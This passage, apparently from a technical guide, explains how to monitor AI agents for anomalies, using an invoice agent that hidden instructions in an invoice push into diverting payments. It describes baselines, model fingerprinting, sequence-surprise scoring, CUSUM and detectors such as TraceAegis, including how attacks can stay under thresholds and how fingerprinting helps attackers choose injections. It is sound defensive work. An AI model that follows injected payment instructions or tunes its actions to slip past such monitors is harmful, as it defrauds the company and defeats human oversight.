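There is no universal threshold. The divergence between one ordinary run and the suspicious run is 0.25, about twenty times the figure for the two months, because four calls is a very small sample. Ordinary repetition can produce values that large. *AgentMark* (2026) compared the action probabilities it elicited from models in repeated runs and found an average divergence of 0.18 on one benchmark and 0.46 on another. Those figures do not come from tool counts, so the company cannot use them as limits for the invoice agent. It can find its own limits by repeatedly splitting March's runs into random halves, as Badertdinov and Golubev did with their coding agents, and measuring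 the divergence that chance alone produces.

### The window

The comparison above would have come out differently with another window, the period from which the baseline takes its runs. *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business AWS, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data, then updating the baseline on a rolling basis. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. It warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous.

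Suppose 4% of runs normally contain a bank edit, and the monitor raises an alert when a week's share exceeds that baseline by more than five percentage points.

| Change in the share of runs with a bank edit | Baseline: previous week | Baseline: previous twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by one point every week | No alert | First alert in week seven |
| Jumps to 20% and stays there | Alert in one week | Alerts in nine weeks running |

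The gradual rise could come from an attacker who diverts a few more suppliers' payments each week. A one-week window misses it, because each week is only a point above the last. The jump could follow a takeover after which many suppliers legitimately change banks. The long window then keeps raising alerts about changes the company knows are harmless.

One answer is to run both the short and the long window and keep a fixed reference period that doesn't update automatically. Alerts from the long window then need a list of known changes beside them, and AWS recommends showing anomalies with deployment events for this reason. It is also sensible to keep flagged runs out of the baseline until someone has investigated them.

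Analysts' verdicts can also change what a monitor flags. In Microsoft's product, when an administrator marks an agent as confirmed safe, this also tells the system to avoid flagging similar activity. If the verdict is wrong, the next intrusion of that type may go unnoticed. Administrators can instead choose a separate option that dismisses a harmless alert but still lets the system flag similar activity.

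Some deviations fade without intervention. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) followed agents with memory as their environments changed. On average, the agents used 10.72 rounds of tool calls per task before a change, 12.70 on the first affected task and 11.21 by the fourth. An alert about the initial 18% rise would have been correct, but the agents were mostly adapting to new conditions.

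### The Agent Stability Index

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026), a much-discussed proposal from January, examines slow change in an agent whose model stays the same. Rath defines agent drift as a progressive decline in behaviour, decisions and cooperation over long series of interactions. To measure it, he combines twelve dimensions into an Agent Stability Index.

| Category | Weight | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|
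| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs for equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning steps; match between confidence and accuracy |
| Tool usage | 0.25 | Tool frequencies; order of calls; values of arguments |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Rate of agreement; messages per handover; adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Length of outputs; new types of error; rate of human intervention |

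Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The index averages the three dimensions in each category and adds up the weighted averages. The first 20 interactions are the baseline, and later ones are grouped into rolling windows of 50. Drift is detected when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

The weights allow large changes to pass. If an agent's tools, their order and their arguments all change completely, the tool category falls to 0, but if the other nine dimensions remain perfect, the index is exactly 0.75, which is not below the threshold. For the accounts-payable agent, the tool category contains most of the evidence of fraud. A quarter of the index also measures coordination between agents, which does not apply to an agent that works alone.

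Rath's results all come from simulations of 847 workflows in enterprise automation, financial analysis and compliance, with agents modelled on GPT-4 and two Claude 3-era models. In half the cases where drift appeared, it was detectable within 73 interactions, using a looser threshold of 0.85. Systems with an index below 0.70 completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable systems, and needed about three times as many human interventions. Three countermeasures together reduced drift by 81.5%: summarising old history, routing work to stable agents, and reminding agents of examples from the baseline period.

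These figures come from a simulation and depend on its assumptions, so they cannot show how often or how quickly real agents drift. The result is also partly circular. The rate of human intervention is one of the twelve dimensions, so systems that need more intervention score lower by definition. Rath calls behavioural boundaries the fastest category to degrade and response consistency the most resilient, but they declined by 46% and 45% over 500 interactions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of metrics, has since adopted the twelve dimensions. The dimensions are useful as a checklist, but a company would have to set the weights and thresholds from its own traces.

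### New, single-use and updated agents

A new agent has no history of its own. Products that monitor human accounts solve this problem with a learning period. For one type of travel alert, Microsoft's learning period lasts for a new user's first 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first. An agent may log in ten times in its first minute, long before it has done a representative range of work.

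A baseline needs far more than 20 runs to capture rare but legitimate actions reliably. If an agent properly edits bank details in 4% of runs, the chance that 20 runs contain no edit is 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. In that case, the next legitimate edit will look unprecedented. When 20 runs contain no edit, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 runs without an edit.

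In the meantime, the company can use the declaration, the kind of task and a peer group on the same model and harness, or a baseline from another firm if the two firms can exchange one. It can also give the agent test invoices, including some with genuine changes of bank, so that the baseline includes rare actions before the agent handles real money. These methods don't determine how much trust a new agent should start with.

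An agent made for a single job will never build up a history. But if the company starts a new sub-agent for each of 60 invoices a day, it can pool the runs of all sub-agents that share a template and have 300 within five working days. Pooling works here because the jobs are alike. An agent created to find out why one supplier was paid twice last year has no similar runs to be compared with, and it may have good reason to open records that no other agent touches. Help Net Security explains that the team then has to judge each action against the agent's assignment and the permissions behind it. Fixed limits, such as a ban on releasing payments, also work without a baseline.

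After a model update, an agent's past behaviour may no longer be a relevant baseline. In the same harness, Badertdinov and Golubev counted an average of 24.4 actions per task for GPT-5.4 and 12.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing a model's settings can have a similar effect. When Badertdinov and Golubev raised Claude Opus 4.8 from low to very high reasoning effort, which makes the model work longer on a problem, the average rose from 31.3 actions to 54.4. A revised instruction file can also change behaviour. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), agents with a new version of their skill file took the required action more often and ran fewer commands.

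An update may also change one measure of an agent's behaviour and barely affect another, so a team that tracks only one may miss the change. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 made nearly the same number of calls to their current environment, about 13 to 14 per task, but GPT-5.4 looked up its past records 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times.

Behaviour does not always keep changing in the same direction from one model version to the next. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave models Python code with small built-in tests. Claude Haiku 3 kept all of the tests, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept all of them. Old baselines, labelled by version, are therefore worth keeping after an update.

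The company can find many changes before the switch by running the same saved requests through both versions. *RADE* (2026) defines drift between versions as the share of requests on which they choose different outcomes, such as answering or escalating to a person. If the old and new versions of the accounts-payable agent differ on 14 of 200 saved invoices, the drift is 0.07, and someone should inspect those 14. Some of the differences may be improvements. Drift does not measure changes within an outcome, so two versions that both choose "pay" count as agreeing even if they pay different accounts. The test should also compare the arguments of each action, such as the account to be paid.

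### How hard security teams find it

The survey of 525 security professionals that the vendor Abnormal AI published in November 2026 suggests that many organisations struggle to define normal behaviour for agents. IT Brew reported that 43.6% had difficulty doing so. Abnormal AI itself reported that 46% were "not at all effective" at it, but the two figures may come from different questions.

This seems hard to reconcile with the 87% of teams that claimed working baselines, but a likely explanation is that some of these teams' baselines largely leave out AI agents. Help Net Security reports that about 76% of respondents maintained baselines for user sign-ins, but only around half did so for AI agents. Respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to extending their baselines.

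Patricia Titus, a field security chief at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that organisations lack a good overview of which agents they have and who governs them. She advises them to find all their agents first and give each an owner, who should then establish what is normal for it. For an accounts-payable agent, the owner would be the person who knows that a supplier's takeover is about to cause a month of genuine changes to bank details.

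## Recognising which model is acting

A baseline for the accounts-payable agent is useful only while the agent runs on the same model and harness, since even an announced model update can halve the number of actions per task. If the company runs the harness on its own machines, it can check the harness version. But it usually rents the model from a service that gives a model's name without showing which model produces the replies.

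Model substitution occurs when a service supplies a model that its stated name does not cover. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, note that a provider, a reseller or a compromised router could do this without the customer noticing. They call it a downgrade only if something like a contract or product tier ranks the models, because a lower price does not prove that a model is worse. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, estimates that a reseller who switches to a cheaper model halfway through an eight-turn conversation saves 52 to 61% of the bill. The saving can exceed half because every call resends the whole conversation so far, so later turns cost the most.

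Behavioural fingerprinting means identifying a model from recurring patterns in what it does. Credentials cannot show which model is acting, because a substitute works under the same account. Attestation could, but only if the provider offers it for the machines that run the model. A fingerprint consists of habits the model already has, so the company can look for it without the provider's help, although the evidence is only statistical. It differs from a watermark, which is a secret signal that someone adds to a model's text or actions so that they can recognise it later.

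### Building a fingerprint

Researchers run known models on the same tasks and label each trace with the model that produced it. They convert every trace into a list of numbers, called features, such as the average pause between actions, how often one type of action follows another, or whether the agent retries after an error. They then train a classifier, a program that learns which features go with which model, and test it on new traces. A simple classifier always assigns a trace to one of the models it was trained on, so it also needs a rule for labelling traces "unknown".

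In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) applied this method to agents that use a web browser. They gave 14 models 1,050 tasks, which involved answering questions from Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. A script in the page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and page changes, and they calculated 41 features from these records. All the models used the same harness.

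They report their results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. A model's precision is the share of the traces attributed to it that it produced, and its recall is the share of its traces that the classifier attributes to it. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6 give 0.96/1.4, or about 0.69. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over all models, so three models with F1 scores of 0.96, 0.70 and 0.50 have a macro F1 of 0.72.

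The paper's introduction calls its headline figure of 96% a macro F1, but this is the score for a single model, Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of Wikipedia questions. The best classifier's macro F1 over all 14 models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the set of tasks. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

Timing features were the most informative, especially how much the pauses between actions varied. The classifier's average macro F1 rose from 0.27 after ten browser events to 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Browser events are smaller steps than tool calls, but a run as short as R, L, E, P would probably still be too short to identify a model, so a company would have to pool many runs.

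Across the 14 models, there was no significant correlation between accuracy and how easy a model was to identify. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of one set of questions correctly and was identified with an F1 of 69%, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B answered 3% correctly and was identified with an F1 of 90%.

The classifier was much weaker at detecting models that were not in its training data. Lugoloobi and colleagues left out one model at a time and measured how well the classifier separated that model's traces from those of the known models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6, and GPT-5.4 reached 0.84 on one set of questions. Seed-2.0-Lite, the easiest model to recognise when it was in the training data, scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets.

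### Watching and probing

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls fingerprinting passive if the observer cannot control what the model is asked, and active if the observer can give it questions or tasks. It calls fingerprinting blind if the observer sees only the effects of the agent's tool calls. A bank that receives payment instructions from the accounts-payable agent is a passive, blind observer. The company that runs the agent sees its whole trace and can give it test invoices.

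Wang and colleagues used active probing to identify the models behind coding agents. They wrote three small programming tasks, each in two versions:

- The agent has to fix a bug. In one version, the instructions also tell it to run the tests before it finishes.
- The agent has to run the tests and fix a bug. In one version, the first test run fails with a temporary error.
- The agent has to change a function according to a specification. In one version, an existing test contradicts the specification.

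The agent's six runs together form one sample, which is converted into 272 features.

On the first task, for example, DeepSeek V4-Pro read the file, edited it and replied. Kimi K2.7 read the file again after the edit, while MiniMax M3 checked for other uses of the function in the program and ran the tests.

The study first appeared in September 2026, and its November revision covers 24 models from eight families in three harnesses. With 15 reference samples for each model in each harness, the method identified the right model for 91.4% of new samples in OpenCode, 98.9% in OpenHands and 96.3% in mini-swe-agent.

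These percentages assume that the model is one of the 24. In a harder test, the method had references for only 16 models and also had to reject samples from unknown ones. In OpenCode, it accepted and correctly named 75.8% of the samples from known models, and wrongly accepted 15% of those from unknown models. Its balanced accuracy was 80.4%, the average of 75.8% and the 85% of unknown samples it correctly rejected. The results in the other two harnesses were almost the same. The unknown models came from the same families as some of the known ones, which probably made them harder to tell apart.

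Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, provoke errors in tool calls and record how the agent repairs them. Their method identified the model correctly in 96.0% of trials with 50 probes, 92.8% with ten and 65.2% with one. Accuracy fell to 77.0% when the classifier counted the repairs but ignored their order. The test covered only six models, all old by 2026 (GPT-4o and versions of Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and Mistral), in one fixed harness, and included no unknown models.

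Probes can be unrelated to the agent's work. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026), in *CAPTA*, use multiple-choice questions that have no right answer. Asked 20 times to choose one of six African animals, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, while Claude Sonnet 5 chose the elephant 18 times and the giraffe twice. Adding one to every count, so that no answer is treated as impossible, gives "elephant" a probability of 19/26 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 1/26 for GPT-5.6-Luna. If an agent answers "elephant", that favours Claude Sonnet 5 by 19 to 1. A second, independent question with the same ratio would make it 361 to 1, so a few questions can be enough. With ten questions, Yan and colleagues identified 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%.

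An agent's behaviour can also reveal which harness it is using. In 92% of runs, Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use, based on behaviour such as how the harness limits the running time of commands and schedules tool calls.

Fingerprinting also helps attackers. Lugoloobi and colleagues point out that if a website recognises which model a visiting agent uses, it can choose a prompt injection known to work on that model.

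### Family, version and deployed system

"It is the same model" can mean several things, and Wang and colleagues stress that evidence for one does not prove the others.

| Claim | Meaning | What a match may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | The model belongs to the same series, such as Llama-3 | Which size or version is running |
| Same version | It is the exact model the company chose | Whether another model behaves the same way on these tests |
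| Same deployed system | The version, harness, instructions and settings are all unchanged | Whether every request goes to that model |

Models from the same family can be hard to tell apart. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, a classifier that used only the first error did no better than chance (50%) at distinguishing the small from the large version of Llama-3 or Qwen-2.5. When it also used the sequence of repairs, accuracy rose to 93% for Llama-3 and 97% for Qwen-2.5. The smaller Llama model often cut the text short and failed again, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting.

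A baseline needs evidence about the whole deployed system, including its settings. Whether a test detects a changed setting depends on how it scores the replies. Tian changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's replies are. A score based on the model's own word probabilities rejected every session with the new temperature, but a classifier trained to tell models apart rarely rejected them. The classifier is better for checking which model is running, but it can miss a change of settings that makes the baseline out of date.

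### Changes of harness, task and history

Many fingerprints stop working in another harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated their test with six models and a second harness. Macro F1 was 0.80 to 0.83 when training and test traces came from the same harness, but only 0.10 to 0.21 when they came from different ones, against a chance level of 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought macro F1 back up to 0.74 to 0.81.

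The multiple-choice questions worked better across different agents. Yan and colleagues used one set of references for seven models in four agents and reached 94.1% accuracy with ten answers and 99.7% with 30. A harness may alter choices between fixed options less than it alters clicks and pauses. But accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 in the agent OpenClaw was only 67.1% with ten answers. OpenClaw adds a warning that outside content is untrusted, which may have changed the model's choices.

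A change of task also affects passive methods. A classifier that Lugoloobi and colleagues trained on one set of Wikipedia questions reached a macro F1 of only 41 or 50% on the other set, and transfer between Wikipedia and Amazon gave 26 to 30%. A company that wants to fingerprint its invoice agent passively should therefore use reference traces from invoice work.

Every new combination of model and harness may need new references. Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain their classifier for 14 models in about three seconds, but collecting the labelled traces took about three days and cost $2,890 in fees for the models they rented. Adding a model to the multiple-choice test is cheaper, at an estimated $4.50 to $17. Identifying the model also gets harder as the list of candidates grows. On one set of questions, macro F1 fell from 0.97 with two models to 0.78 with 14.

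Conversation history is a harder problem, because a model that continues another model's conversation picks up some of the other's style. Tian had Claude Sonnet write the first four turns and another model the fifth. A text classifier's detection rate for DeepSeek fell from 97% in its own conversations to 72% when it took over from Sonnet. For Claude Haiku, a cheaper model from Sonnet's vendor, the rate fell from 87% to 54%.

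Long conversations can also make the genuine model look like a substitute. When Tian asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones. A test based on such random choices, with its threshold set on fresh conversations, wrongly flagged Gemma as a substitute in every long conversation and Claude Sonnet in 28% of them.

Tian's remedy is to compare replies to the same history. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model four times and ranks the service's reply among the four new ones by how typical it is of that model. A reply from the official model ranks last one time in five by chance, so the auditor must combine several turns. After four turns, the test detected 81% of sessions with a substitute model and wrongly flagged 5.6% of those without one. The 16 extra calls cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet. These experiments used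 chat text, and how well the results apply to agents that make tool calls remains to be tested.

Deliberate disguise can also reduce accuracy, although in these studies it usually left some of the fingerprint intact.

### Keeping or replacing a baseline

Wang and colleagues' method tests whether a service's behaviour supports its stated model name, contradicts it or matches no known model. If the behaviour supports the name, and the harness and settings have not changed, the company can keep its baseline. A match does not justify raising the agent's trust level, because the method, like attestation, could give the same result in the run with the changed bank account.

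After any other verdict, the company should repeat the test before it discards anything. In the harder OpenCode test, about 24% of samples from known models were rejected or misnamed. At that error rate, a company that tested an honest service once a month would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.758⁴) of at least one false alarm within four months, assuming the results were independent. The repeat should use the same harness version and settings as the references, and a comparable history. As with other flagged runs, the company should keep new runs out of the baseline until the cause is clear.

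If the mismatch persists, the old baseline no longer applies to new runs, and the company should treat the agent as it would after a model update. If the fingerprint points to a version that already has a baseline, the company can reasonably use that baseline provisionally. Investigators may still need the old baseline for earlier runs. Runs between the last match and the first mismatch could have come from either model, so the company should leave them out of both baselines.

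## Detecting unusual sequences of actions

The company permits every action in the suspicious run: reading the invoice (R), looking up the supplier (L), editing the bank details (E) and paying (P). After a genuine change of bank, the agent normally matches the invoice to the purchase order (M) before paying, but in this run it pays straight after the edit. A monitor that checks each action separately would not detect the missing step.

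Tool responses can also be unusual only in context. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) uses a language model to measure how unlikely a tool's response is, first given only the tool's description and then given the whole run so far. A response that contradicts an earlier one can look normal by the first measure and stand out only by the second. For example, a supplier's account number ending in 8843 looks normal unless the same database returned one ending in 2210 for that supplier a minute earlier. A failed call shows the opposite pattern, because an error message is already unlikely given the description alone.

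### A Markov model of the invoice run

A first-order Markov model gives each action a probability that depends only on the action before it. Suppose the agent's history yields the probabilities below, where H means the agent hands the invoice to a person. Every run starts with R and ends with P or H.

| After | L | M | E | P | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 0.97 | – | – | – | 0.03 |
| L | – | 0.95 | 0.02 | – | 0.03 |
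| M | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| E | – | 0.80 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The usual run, R-L-M-P, has a probability of 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.829. The suspicious run, R-L-E-P, has a probability of 0.97 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.00194, or about one run in 515.

Such products soon become tiny, so it is easier to work with surprise, which is −log₂ of the probability and is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and each further bit halves the probability. The surprises of the steps add up to that of the run:

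- R-L-M-P: 0.044 + 0.074 + 0.152 = 0.27 bits
- R-L-E-P: 0.04 + 5.64 + 3.32 = 9.0 bits

A genuine change of bank, R-L-E-M-P, includes the same 5.64 bits for the edit but totals only 6.2 bits, because a match after an edit is normal. Leaving out the match accounts for the other 2.8 bits.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) describes how to fit a Markov model to agent traces, basically by counting how often each action follows another. If 20 of 1,000 lookups led to an edit, the estimated probability is 0.02. A step that never occurred would get a probability of zero and infinite surprise, so the method adds one to every count. The invoice model has six possible next states (four intermediate actions and two endings), so a payment straight after a lookup, unseen in 1,000 lookups, gets a probability of 1/1,006, or about 10 bits of surprise. With a history of only 20 lookups, it would get 1/26,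 or 4.7 bits. A monitor with a short history therefore assigns only mild surprise to unprecedented steps.

Estimates of what follows a rare action are also unreliable. If 1,000 lookups led to 20 edits, the figure of 0.10 for a payment straight after an edit comes from two runs. The true rate could be from about 1% to 32% (at 95% confidence), so the suspicious run could measure between 7.4 and 12 bits. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which built a similar model from agents' tool calls, left out any action with fewer than 20 occurrences, a cutoff the bank edit would only just meet.

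A first-order model also predicts each action from only the one before it. When the agent pays after a match, the model cannot take into account whether the agent had edited the bank details before the match. A second-order model can, because it uses the last two actions, but it has up to 80 free probabilities to estimate instead of 20. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* chooses between the two with the Akaike information criterion, which favours the second-order model only if it raises the natural logarithm of the data's probability by more than the number of extra parameters, here 60. The paper fitted models to half of the traces from seven controlled test systems and used them to predict how often runs in the other half would succeed within a given number of steps. The predictions were off by at most 5.3 percentage points, but the method has not yet been tested on raw traces from standard agent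 benchmarks.

### Setting a threshold

The invoice model allows only eight different runs, so the effect of any threshold can be calculated exactly.

| Run | Probability | Surprise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| R-L-M-P | 0.829 | 0.27 |
| R-L-M-H | 0.092 | 3.4 |
| R-H | 0.030 | 5.1 |
| R-L-H | 0.029 | 5.1 |
| R-L-E-M-P | 0.0140 | 6.2 |
| R-L-E-P | 0.0019 | 9.0 |
| R-L-E-H | 0.0019 | 9.0 |
| R-L-E-M-H | 0.0016 | 9.3 |

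A threshold of 8 bits flags the last three, which make up 0.54% of normal runs. At 60 invoices a day, that is about one alert every three days. A threshold of 6 bits flags every run with a bank edit, or just over one a day, and 5 bits produces nearly five alerts a day. A company can choose the threshold based on how many alerts its staff can investigate, though how many of those alerts are true also depends on how common harmful runs are.

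The table also shows that surprise measures rarity rather than danger. In R-L-E-H, the agent edits the bank details but leaves the payment to a person, which is safer than paying at once, yet the run has the same score as R-L-E-P. R-L-E-M-H, in which the agent includes a match and also leaves the payment to a person, has the highest score.

Most agents have too many possible runs to list. A team can instead score a few thousand normal runs that it did not use to fit the model. It can then set the threshold at the score that only, say, 0.5% of those runs exceed.

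Surprise adds up with every step, so the score has to account for a run's length. At 0.15 bits per step, 60 ordinary steps total 9 bits, as much as the suspicious run. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for length but dilutes short anomalies. If a 60-step run contains the suspicious edit and payment, its average is only 0.29 bits per step. A better measure for long runs is the highest total over any three consecutive steps, which is about 9.1 bits for this run and 0.45 for an ordinary one.

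### Adding up small deviations

An attacker may keep every run below the threshold. Suppose hidden instructions make the agent divert three payments a day, and the agent still matches the purchase order each time. Each run follows R-L-E-M-P and scores 6.2 bits, so a threshold of 8 bits misses them all.

The daily total contains more evidence. In the invoice model, 60 normal runs have an expected total of 59 bits, with a standard deviation of about 13. Replacing three ordinary runs with diverted payments adds about 18 bits, which is too little to stand out on any one day. Statisticians use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to detect small changes that persist. Each day, the monitor subtracts the expected total and an allowance from the actual total, then adds the result to a running sum, which resets to zero if it falls below zero. The allowance is usually half the increase the monitor should detect,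 which is 9 bits here, so the monitor subtracts 68 bits a day. In this example, it raises an alert when the sum passes 50.

| Day | Total surprise | Minus 68 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 82 | 14 | 19 |
| 3 | 66 | −2 | 17 |
| 4 | 79 | 11 | 28 |
| 5 | 84 | 16 | 44 |
| 6 | 75 | 7 | 51 |

No single day comes near 98 bits, which is three standard deviations above the mean, but the running sum triggers an alert on day six. By then, 18 payments have gone to the wrong accounts. A lower limit would catch the attack sooner but raise more false alarms. Restarting the sum from zero prevents months of unusually quiet days from building up a large negative total that an attack would have to cancel out before triggering an alert.

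The company also has to decide which runs' scores to add together. Suppose the agent follows an instruction in an invoice on Monday and changes a supplier's bank account, then processes another invoice from that supplier in the usual way on Tuesday. Tuesday's run scores 0.27 bits, although it sends money to a criminal. To connect the two runs, the monitor has to add up evidence for each supplier as well as for each agent.

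### From system calls to agents

The system-call baselines of Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji developed from *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996), which was inspired by how the immune system distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones. The method listed which calls normally followed each other within a short window, then counted mismatches in new traces. It used no probabilities and ignored the calls' arguments.

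A simplified version for the invoice agent uses windows of three actions. A history of R-L-M-P and R-L-E-M-P contains the windows R-L-M, L-M-P, R-L-E, L-E-M and E-M-P. The suspicious run, R-L-E-P, contains R-L-E, which is known, and L-E-P, which is new, so one of its two windows is a mismatch. But if the history contained even one run of R-L-E-P, L-E-P would count as normal.

*DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a neural network instead of a list of known sequences. The network reads the types of the most recent messages in a system log and ranks the types that could come next. DeepLog flags the next message if its type is not among the top candidates. In the invoice model, the ranking after a lookup is match, handover, edit. A monitor that accepts the top two would flag every bank edit, and one that accepts the top three would flag none. DeepLog uses separate models for the values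 inside messages, so it can also detect an unusual value in a normal sequence.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) applies a related type of network to agents. The network learns to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of actions, and to recognise whether a sequence fits the task. A sequence it reconstructs badly is probably malformed. The network's F1 score was between 0.88 and 0.94 when harmless and faulty runs were equally common. A check takes 32 milliseconds, which Advani found to be 17 to 27 times faster than having a language model judge the run.

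For agents, the content of tool calls may matter more than their order. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained classifiers on 605 harmless and 3,797 attacked runs. Their performance was measured by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random attacked run higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Classifiers that saw little more than tool names and response lengths reached about 0.64. Adding the text of the arguments and responses raised this to 0.89 or more. The best result, 0.975, came from simple classifiers that pooled the text of all the calls and ignored their order.

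Order may still matter. The attacks in this dataset worked by changing arguments and responses, so most of the evidence was bound to be there. Also, the harmless runs came from eight models and the attacked runs from only one, so the classifiers may have learned partly to recognise the model. The fingerprinting experiments show that this is possible.

Zavrak also found that the choice of test runs can inflate results. When runs of the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data, the classifier without text scored 0.898 instead of 0.640, largely because it had learned which tools go with which task. This is a reason to be cautious about any published score for a detector tested on tasks from its training data.

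### TraceAegis

TraceAegis (Liu et al., October 2025) needs only the tool calls and their results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

TraceAegis first assigns every tool to a level, based on how early the tool appears in normal traces. In the clinic scenario, the agent fetches a list of symptom keywords (level one), asks which departments suit the patient (level two) and gets a checklist from each department (level three). TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It then splits each trace into units with one tool per level, so a patient with ankle pain and anxiety produces one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry.

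Next, a language model turns each unit into a rule with conditions, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges similar rules. TraceAegis then checks whether each unit in a new trace has appeared before. If so, a language model checks whether the conditions also hold. TraceAegis marks the whole run as abnormal if either check fails.

The test data contained 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, one for a clinic and one for corporate procurement. Half of the abnormal traces had calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half had calls in a familiar order but with contents that did not fit together. Liu and colleagues gave the same traces directly to five language models and compared their verdicts with those of TraceAegis running on the same models. They do not report false-positive rates, but their other scores imply these rates and a test set with 300 normal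 traces per agent. The table shows the implied rates for the two best models.

| Agent and model | Recall: model alone | Recall: with TraceAegis | False-positive rate: model alone | False-positive rate: with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 97.0% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 96.3% | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Procurement, GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 93.3% | 2.3% | 6.0% |
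| Procurement, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 93.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |

TraceAegis caught many more abnormal runs, but in three of the four cases it also raised more false alarms. Its best F1 score was 0.965 for the clinic and 0.936 for procurement, although the paper's introduction swaps the two figures.

TraceAegis's accuracy depends heavily on the underlying model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the implied false-positive rates were 36% for the clinic and 22% for procurement. In procurement, TraceAegis caught all 150 abnormal traces whose actions came in an unfamiliar order, whichever model it used. With Gemma, however, it caught only 64 of the 150 whose actions came in a familiar order, because it relies on the model to detect contents that do not fit.

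Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed stages. The company's testers attacked the agent. In one case, they hid a payload in a configuration file, which made the agent write its report before it had finished verifying the results. TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. Liu and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate for this test.

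Sorting actions into levels can hide the missing match that makes the suspicious payment odd. The match comes third in R-L-M-P and the edit comes third in R-L-E-M-P, so the published algorithm puts both actions on the same level. It then splits the legitimate R-L-E-M-P into two units, R-L-M-P and R-L-E-P. R-L-E-P, the suspicious order, is now a known unit, so a run that skips the match passes the first check. It may also pass the second if the hidden instruction looks like an ordinary notice of a new account. The company would also need a fixed rule that every payment requires a match.

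Tracking where each argument came from can also improve the check. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) records whether a value came from the user's request, a trusted source or an untrusted one, and blocks calls that do not fit known legitimate runs. For the bank edit, it would distinguish an account number typed by the clerk from one found in an invoice. A language model compares unresolved cases with the user's request.

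### TrajAD

TraceAegis flags a run without needing examples of faults. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) instead trains a small language model on faulty traces to identify the first faulty step. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between detectors that judge a whole run and those that locate the anomaly within it.

Labelled faulty traces are scarce, so the researchers made their own. They started with correct traces of 13 tasks in reasoning, mathematics, programming, web navigation and simulated physical environments. In each trace they chose a step, usually in the middle, and introduced one of three kinds of fault:

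- The agent reasons wrongly, or calls the wrong tool or the right tool with wrong arguments.
- It repeats itself or takes a pointless detour but still completes the task.
- It carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

A strong language model then wrote the rest of each trace so that it followed from the fault. The researchers knew which step to label because they had placed each fault themselves. They paired the resulting 31,742 faulty traces with the originals, for a total of 63,484. People who checked a sample of 500 agreed with the labelled type of fault in 96.2% of cases and with its labelled position in 94.5%.

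The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on this data and held back 10% for testing. TrajAD had a recall of 82.5% and a precision of 82.9%. Models of similar size that were not trained on this data had lower recall, from 28.5% for Phi-3-Mini to 69.6% for Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues do not report TrajAD's false-positive rate, and their published scores are not enough to estimate it reliably.

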